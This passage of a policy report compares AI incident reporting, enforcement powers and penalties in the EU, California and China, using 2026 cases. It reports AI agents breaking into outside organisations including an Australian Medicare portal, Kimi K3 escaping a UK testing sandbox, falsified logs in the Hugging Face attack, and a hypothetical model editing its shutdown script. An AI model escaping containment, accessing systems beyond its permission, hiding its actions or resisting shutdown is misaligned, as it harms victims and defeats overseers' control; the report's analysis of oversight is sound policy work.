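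OpenAI probably owed a report under the EU rules. It has signed the Code, and the better reading puts a cyberattack by its model in the five-day category. The Commission's guidelines cover the period before release if a company plans to release the model, which counters a possible objection that the duty doesn't reach a model OpenAI hadn't placed on the market. If OpenAI knew of its agents' role by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the report would have been due by 18 July, three days before the incident became public. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent one.

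The Commission could have done little about a late report at the time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. Later updates to the AI Office would have been due after that date, and the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over such escapes by early December.

China's rules didn't apply because neither company's systems were Chinese. If the same incident had happened between two companies in Hangzhou, the victim would have had to report a sufficiently serious intrusion within four hours, while the developer might not have had to report it.

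Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents. The German case is the clearest test of the EU rules because the victim was in the EU. If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI either reported the incident confidentially or missed the deadline by months.

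### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

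SB 53 didn't require a report of this breach either, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. It doesn't count a loss of privacy as harm, even when the data are medical. The EU's definition is broader, because access to health records could breach duties that protect fundamental rights, and the Code separately lists cyberattacks. Neither the Act's definition of a serious incident nor the Code's deadlines require the victim to be in the EU. OpenAI could still argue that an EU regulator has no authority over an incident at an Australian portal. If the AI Office disagreed, a report in September would be late by any of the Code's deadlines, assuming OpenAI had known about the breach since June.

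Even full compliance with the EU or California rules would not necessarily have helped Australia, because both require developers to report to their own supervisors and neither requires them to notify the attacked organisation. SB 53's list of bodies to which California can forward a report includes the federal government but no foreign government. China requires the operator of the damaged network to report, which would have put the information in the right country, but only if the operator had noticed the intrusion. Both duties are useful in a case like this one, because the developer can trace what its agent did and the victim knows what was on the server.

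### Moonshot's Kimi K3

In August, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox of the UK's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported in September. A sandbox is a closed environment where testers can watch a model without letting it reach real systems. Outside researchers made the case known, and a public body presumably learned of it without any reporting rule, since the sandbox belonged to a government institute.

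No regime appears to have required Moonshot to report. K3 was probably trained with less than 10^26 operations, in which case California only encourages a report. California would not have required one for a larger model either, since nobody was hurt and its deception category covers only deception of a model's own developer. If K3 did no harm outside the sandbox, the event was not a serious incident under the AI Act. China's rules would apply only if the model had damaged systems in China.

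The Code calls an event like this a near miss, meaning a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories, which do not include Moonshot, record near misses as part of their monitoring after release. But they send the AI Office an incident report about a near miss only if a serious incident happens later and they see a connection, which is too late for the near miss to serve as a warning. They would also have to consider the near miss when they next updated their risk assessment, which for the most capable models can be up to six months away.

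### Proposals to change SB 53

Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, said that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. This is plausible because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Someone would still have had to judge whether the attack increased that risk, but the bill did not require an injury. Developers would also have had to report within 72 hours. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes that SB 53 did not keep this deadline.

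In September, Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, in asking the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Such a pact would bind only its signatories and would not change the reporting rules.

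*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, proposed that the law should also apply before a frontier model's training and testing are finished. Developers would have to watch for possible serious incidents during that time. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting round a company's own controls.

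OpenAI's proposal would fix the most obvious gap, and the word "could" suggests that it would cover some failed attempts. But an incident would need to threaten both the victim's security controls and its confidential information, so an agent that broke into a company and deleted its files without reading them might not count. An agent that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching an outside system would not count either. The definition closely fits the incident OpenAI had just gone through, and a legislature should probably write a wider one.

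California has not amended the law so far. OpenAI's request came ten days before the end of the legislative session. The legislature did enact other bills, including AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). On 27 October an Assembly committee held an oversight hearing on SB 53 (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, promised a package of bills in the next session. Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to draw up AI safety recommendations. Anthropic had also written to him to support giving courts the power to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

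*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs. It describes how officials sort incident reports as one of the early choices likely to shape the state's handling of AI risk for years. Officials may have few reports to sort, however. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If no event has met the law's definitions, the first annual summary could be almost empty, even though AI agents broke into several organisations during the year.

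Other American lawmakers have chosen shorter deadlines. New York's law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, as would the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, an earlier federal proposal had allowed 15 days, and three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers require no harm. SB 53 would let Cal OES accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if the federal reports never went to California, so the state could know less about its own companies under a better rule.

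### Near misses or only actual harm

The three cases are a good argument for reporting near misses. Each caused little or no damage, but regulators learned something important from each about what current models do when a restriction keeps them from a goal. If the duty to report begins only with an injury, someone must be hurt before a report is required, and other companies may have the same weakness. A report of the escape at one laboratory in May could have led the others to check their own test environments in June.

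Starting early also helps preserve records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of an approaching incident are often scattered and short-lived, and that companies easily overwrite them before realising anything serious has happened. A company that has to report near misses also has to keep the logs. In the Hugging Face case, some of the logs were also false, which is harder for an investigator to detect months later.

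One argument for requiring reports only of actual harm is that reporting near misses would produce too many reports. If a laboratory ran 200,000 agent tasks a day and its monitoring flagged one in 2,000 as an attempt to get round a restriction, it would have 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would be trivial, such as an agent trying to open a folder without permission. Officials who received them all would probably stop reading them and could miss an important one. A Cal OES spokesperson made a milder version of this point, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

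A detailed incident report can be dangerous. An account of how an agent left its test environment describes a weakness that may still exist there, and perhaps at other companies that use the same software. A state office that collects these reports becomes a target for hackers. SB 53 limits this risk by keeping incident reports out of public records and requiring officials to consider security before sharing them. Its strictest protection limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but applies only to reports on internal use of models. The state could extend that protection to all incident reports without first broadening the reporting trigger.

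The fear of punishment is harder to deal with. A company that tests its models thoroughly will find more near misses than one that barely looks, so the careful company can seem the most dangerous if judged by its number of reports. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack and soon faced an investigation by the Attorney General and demands for records from members of Congress. Those may well be justified, but a competitor could conclude that it is safer not to look too closely. The Code partly addresses this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but SB 53 has no such clause. For about fifty years, American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system for AI would need to send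 reports to someone other than the Attorney General.

Near misses can also reach the authorities through employees. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. But an engineer has to be confident that the danger is substantial before relying on the legal protection, and an odd test result will rarely provide that confidence.

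A sensible rule would require a developer to report within days if its model acts on systems outside the environment the developer put it in, or conceals its actions from the developer during real work, even if no one is hurt. Such events seem rare enough for officials to read every report. Attempts that the developer's controls stopped could instead be counted confidentially every three months in SB 53's existing summaries on internal use. This rule would have required prompt reports in the Hugging Face, Medicare and German cases, with a copy to the organisation attacked. The K3 case is harder because the testers saw the escape and the developer, Moonshot, didn't. The duty to report would have to fall on the testers, or on Moonshot from the day they told it.

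## Powers and technical capacity of the regulators

An incident report helps only if officials have the legal authority to act on it and the staff, computing power and access to models to do so. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, but its safety unit had only about 40 people in mid-2026. In China and the United States, the bodies best able to test a frontier model cannot stop its release.

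### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act gives the AI Office three powers over providers of general-purpose models, and Lawfare describes these powers as a sequence. Officials can first demand documents and information, such as test results and model reports. If the answers don't settle whether a company is complying, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code. If they find a breach or a serious systemic risk, they can require the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

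Before the second and third steps, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The developer of the model that edits its shutdown script might offer to run a separate monitoring program. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer could not drop the monitor even if it slowed the model down. EU competition officials settle cases in much the same way. This approach suits AI because the technology can change before an investigation ends, but it only works if officials can judge whether a monitor is effective.

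The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, the same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. If the ceiling for these failures were lower, a provider with something to hide might choose to withhold information. (Lawfare gives a ceiling of 1% for these failures, which does not match Article 101.)

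Because companies don't need approval before a release, officials will usually act after a model is already on sale.

### Staff, access and computing power

Shortly before the enforcement powers began, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit has about a quarter of that number, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

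As a rough calculation, suppose ten companies each release four models with systemic risk in a year, and a proper evaluation of each model takes five people six weeks. The evaluations would take 1,200 person-weeks, about two-thirds of the 1,760 that 40 people would work in a year of 44 working weeks. They would still have to read updated model reports, handle incidents and conduct investigations. The Digital Omnibus has added to the office's work by giving it sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office will therefore have to choose a few models to examine closely and accept the companies' word on most of the others.

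A Scientific Panel of outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, advises on how to classify and evaluate models. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models' reasoning, and models that improve themselves. Most members work in academia, though, and they serve renewable two-year terms alongside their main jobs. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model.

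Computing power is probably a smaller problem than access. If a company hosts its own model, its servers can run most of the tests, and an evaluator needs little more than an account without the usual limits. It is harder to find out what a criminal could do with stolen weights after retraining the model to remove its refusals. Evaluators would need to retrain a copy on the company's machines or receive the weights, which the company guards closely. Article 92 allows the AI Office to ask for access by "appropriate technical means", but a company could dispute whether that covers retraining.

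### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, described supervision before August as very cooperative. In the new requests, the office assumed that companies had used that time to prepare, and it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office started with a general check on providers instead of waiting for one to fail.

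Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

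That question had become urgent over the summer, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Each had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Formal powers can help here because the AI Office can ask OpenAI how well its safeguards worked in the Hugging Face attack, a question the outside investigators had agreed not to examine, and can fine the company for a misleading answer.

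On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, neither company faced a formal proceeding, and opening one would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

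Any fine could take years. Lawfare compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023, a few months after the duties began. It fined X €120 million two years later. An AI developer might replace its best model several times in that period, so the Commission's early requests and any binding commitments are likely to matter more than the eventual fine.

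### The dispute over the research exemption

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and several lawyers have concluded that the Act does not cover these incidents. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

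The Act's wording supports the companies more clearly, since Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. Their argument about incentives is also reasonable. A company tests its model's hacking skills partly because the Act requires it to look for dangerous capabilities. If an accident during such a test could lead to a fine, some companies might test less, or only in ways that are unlikely to reveal those capabilities.

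The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the *development* of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have almost no effect. The Commission can also argue that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that agents moving through Hugging Face's live servers were clearly outside the laboratory. This second argument is weaker because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to be on those servers.

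Whether the testing exemption in Article 2(8) applies may depend largely on which model was involved. The exemption should not protect the provider of a model that was already on the market when it broke out, because that model was not being tested "prior to" its release. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. The exemption is strongest for a model like that.

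The exemption for scientific research may be narrower than it looks. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings under which the Act would cover models used only internally, and pays particular attention to how complex this exemption is. The word "solely" creates the difficulty for companies, because a laboratory that uses an internal model to write code for its next commercial product is not using it only for science. Andrš concludes that companies can't assume the Act exempts a model because they keep it in-house.

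The Commission seems to have the better case on released models and on weaknesses in how a company contains all of its models. Its case on a single unreleased research model is much less certain. If it lost on the exemption, the most capable models could be outside EU supervision during the months when only their developers use them. Timing is also a problem. The Hugging Face attack took place before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026, so the companies can argue that it may not penalise conduct from that period. The Commission could avoid this argument by asking whether the same weak containment continued after that date, which may be one reason to ask how models run now.

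### California's penalties

Only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and only against large developers. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The law does not explain how to count violations, so if an executive repeated the same false claim in ten interviews, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or ten.

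SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model, hold back a release or order a withdrawal. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under the state's general investigative powers but needs some reason to investigate. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this its main criticism of the law. With no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

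The cases so far fit that description. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Attorney General began investigating the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI's own disclosure. As of early December 2026, neither case appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

Cal OES is in an even weaker position. It receives companies' reports, but SB 53 does not let it inspect a company, demand more detail or impose a fine. It usually coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. That experience would be valuable after an AI disaster but helps little in judging whether a summary of a biology test is sound.

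The companies also disclosed little before the law. In CalMatters (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the state's expert report on frontier AI, welcomed the disclosure the law would bring. Only three of the 13 companies his group had recently studied regularly reported incidents, and the average transparency score had fallen over the year.

### What Carnegie recommends

The Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November 2026 is the fullest study of how California is implementing SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues start from the dilemma that officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait for certainty. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that government bodies can check.

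The report's recommendations are mostly about verification. It says California needs better incident reports, more organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' practices, and a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely. The state still has to decide basic matters such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The report predicts that incidents like those of the summer will become more frequent and more consequential, which leaves less time for these decisions. This supports ARI's complaint, although the Carnegie group regards SB 53 as a critical first step and ARI was arguing against copying it nationally.

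The pool of experts is small, as the report's list of contributors shows. Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Cal OES, which helps the state, but another has joined Anthropic and an outside adviser has gone to OpenAI. A regulator that has to recruit from the same few dozen people as the companies it supervises will find it hard to match their pay. California's new auditing system could supply some of the missing evaluators, provided that the auditors understand frontier models and the companies use their services.

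### Whistleblowers

Because California has no inspectors, employees are its most important source of information. SB 53 protects some of them against retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The protection probably would not cover a technician who maintains test servers and notices that an agent has reached the open internet, or a contractor who labels data and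 sees a model giving good advice on nerve agents, because neither has a job in risk management.

California's general whistleblower statute protects a wider range of employees, but it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. This seriously limits its use for frontier AI, because releasing a dangerous model is not in itself illegal in California. An employee would have to show a reasonable belief that the company had broken the law, for instance by violating its own framework.

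In the EU, people who work with model providers can use a secure reporting tool that the AI Office launched in August 2026. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report through a separate channel. EU whistleblower law protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, but its protection against dismissal depends on each member state's law. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but would have to rely on American law for protection if the employer found out.

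### China's control over services

The CAC can stop a public AI service in ways that EU and California regulators cannot. It can block a chatbot before launch by refusing its filing. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also warn a provider, order it to correct a problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Officials can also summon executives to explain themselves, which is common in Chinese regulation and often effective because the company will need their approval again.

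Fines for Chinese AI companies come mostly from other statutes. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for breaches with especially serious consequences. The personal information law sets the highest fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, but these are for misusing personal data rather than for releasing a dangerous model.

The CAC also runs campaigns lasting several months, each targeting one kind of violation across many companies. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. It could not have tested each model much while handling so many cases in a few weeks.

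China Briefing attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. No publicly known case concerned loss of control or help with weapons or offensive hacking. Such a case could have happened in private, since the CAC does not explain its refusals, but companies learn little from penalties that are not made public.

The CAC would not necessarily need new powers to act on those risks. The Interim Measures already forbid services from generating content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and a regulator could easily apply that ban to instructions for making a pathogen. It would be harder to apply to an agent that rewrites its shutdown script, because the danger is in what the agent does, not in any text it produces.

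### Who can test a frontier model in China

In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main purpose was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem set up to test models itself.

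Several of its members do test models for safety, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a state think tank), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of these tests cover the government's traditional concerns, such as output that harms the country's image. Others resemble Western tests of catastrophic risk, such as whether a model can advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues cautioned that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear, but Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since published much more detailed tests.

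China therefore has people who could find the biology problem in the earlier example, but they work at research institutes that cannot hold up a release, while the CAC's compulsory tests are about content. The think tank also belongs to the industry ministry, which both promotes and regulates Chinese technology. Linking the institutes to the CAC's process would need only an instruction to send certain models to one of them before filing. That would probably give China stronger checks before release than the EU has, at least for public services.

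### The export order against Anthropic

The US Department of Commerce took the fastest action against a frontier model in 2026, under a law that has little to do with AI safety. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it controlled access to a model as well as the model itself.

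Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version with added safeguards against hacking, only three days earlier. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the company switched both models off for all users because it could not serve only American customers without checking everyone's nationality. The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

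The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security. It had never used these powers in this way, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic told the newspaper that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model, according to Lawrence's (2026) *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

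Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told members of Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When they asked whether the bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within NIST, according to S&P Global. The arrangement makes sense in principle, because one office does the testing and another can act on the results. But outsiders could not check how well it worked, since the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it.

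The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, following a review with Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which implies that the risks had changed.

The episode shows that the federal government can take a commercial model off the market within hours. Neither California nor the AI Office could have moved that quickly. But export law governs who gets a technology, so it gives the department no obvious way to deal with a domestic user who wants to make a weapon, or with an agent that escapes from an American laboratory into an American company. The company also had no published standard to meet in advance, so other developers could not learn from the episode what would prompt the government to act.

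### The lawsuits

No Californian regulator can order companies to stop developing or deploying new AI models. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court, seeking such an order, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

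Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a broad state statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on SB 53. The statute lets a court order a company to stop a practice, but private plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property. The plaintiff groups claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument has a reasonable chance of establishing their right to sue.

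The plaintiffs would find it much harder to win. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The hacking claim has the firmest basis, because unauthorised access to computers is already a crime, although the companies will say that they never intended it. No statute forbids developing superintelligence. The companies can also point out that Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and that the legislature passed a disclosure law the following year. Under the law the plaintiffs are suing under, Californian judges sometimes decline to issue orders that would make them the day-to-day regulators of a complex industry, and a freeze on frontier models would come close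 to that.

Even a weak claim could bring out useful evidence. If it survives the first motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents that Cal OES has no power to request.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Reuters, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reported that the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. No regulator had obtained anything comparable from OpenAI by then, though the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

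### Fines compared with revenue

The maximum fines look very different relative to developers' revenue. The table uses the example company with $2 billion in annual revenue and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lawfare puts 3% of Alphabet's annual revenue at more than €9 billion, which implies revenue above €300 billion.

| Maximum fine | Company with $2 billion in revenue | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
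| EU: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million, or 11 days' revenue | More than €9 billion, or 11 days' revenue |
| California: $1 million per violation | About four and a half hours' revenue | Less than two minutes' revenue |
| China: 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | About six hours' revenue | No public AI service in mainland China |

Alibaba had revenue of nearly 1 trillion yuan in the year to March 2025, so the maximum Chinese penalty equals about five minutes of its revenue. California's $1 million penalty is small even for the companies it affects most. For a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, it is 0.2% of revenue. It might persuade a company to file a report on time, since filing costs less.

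Persuading a company to delay a product is harder. Suppose the example company expects a new model to earn $20 million a month, and fixing its biology problem would take three months. The delay would cost $60 million, the same as the maximum EU fine. But if the company puts the chance of receiving that fine at one in five, the expected fine is $12 million. At the same odds, the expected fine for a single violation in California is $200,000. If the company considered only money, it would release the model without the fix in either place.

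Losing a market is a much stronger threat than a fine. If the company earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a withdrawal order that stopped its sales there for three months would cost it about $125 million, twice the maximum fine. A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home could lose almost everything if the CAC refused its filing. The export order against Anthropic was also potentially expensive. A company that lost all its sales for 18 days would lose more than the EU's maximum fine, which is about 11 days' revenue, although Anthropic could keep selling its older models. But companies know that officials will hesitate to use such powers against a model that hospitals, banks and government offices rely on.

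Even the threat of paying compensation afterwards has limits. According to the November complaint, Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough, a larger fine or damages award gives it no more reason to be careful.

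## How likely the rules are to last

A safety rule is useful only while it is in force and officials apply it. Its durability is how hard it is to repeal, override, delay or leave unenforced. The body that made a rule can repeal it, but only a higher authority can override it, as Congress can with a California statute. Lawmakers can also delay a rule's start date, and a regulator can fail to enforce it.

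| Rule | Repeal | Override | Delay | Leave unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for systemic-risk models | Slow; needs the Commission, Parliament and Council | Only by the EU's own courts | Possible within months if the institutions agree | The main risk |
| SB 53 | Unlikely | The main risk, from Congress or a federal court | Already in force | A real risk, with one enforcer and no known penalty |
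| China's Interim Measures | Easy for the ministries that issued them | Possible through a national AI law | Already in force | Unlikely for content, common for catastrophic risk |
| China's Framework | Easy; TC260 rewrites it every year | Any binding rule prevails over it | No legal deadlines to move | Always possible, since nobody has to follow it |

### The order against state AI laws

California's legislature is unlikely to repeal SB 53. The chair of the Assembly committee that oversees the law has promised more AI bills, and OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has asked the state to strengthen it. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but a successor who disliked the law would still need the legislature's votes to repeal it.

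The threat to state AI laws comes from the federal government. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, and in 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar them from regulating AI through a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered most burdensome and could withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order also asked for a legislative proposal for Congress.

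A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts and Congress. The government could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce because developers sell their models nationwide. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A free speech argument has better prospects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 also requires companies to publish material, though a summary of a biology test is closer to ordinary product information than a company's definition of hate speech is. If the free speech argument succeeded, it would probably remove the publication duties but not the confidential incident reports.

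SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and is still in force. Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill the following spring despite the order. The order did give members of Congress the goal of passing the preemption the White House wanted. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft, which aimed to do this but was mostly about children's online safety and copyright. The proposals that matter for SB 53 came later.

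### Three years of preemption

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have checked the leading laboratories. In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

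Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, although Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. In practice, federal duties for developers would have replaced those in SB 53. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". California's attorney general could have sued under the federal law even if the Justice Department did nothing. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so SB 53 could have taken effect again after three years unless Congress extended the ban.

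Three years is a long time in AI, however, and a state that discovered a new danger in the first month could not have written a rule for developers until the preemption expired. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a federal maximum.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to SB 53

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version in July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of talks, according to an account on Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press statements. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new one.

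The narrower preemption has no end date. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

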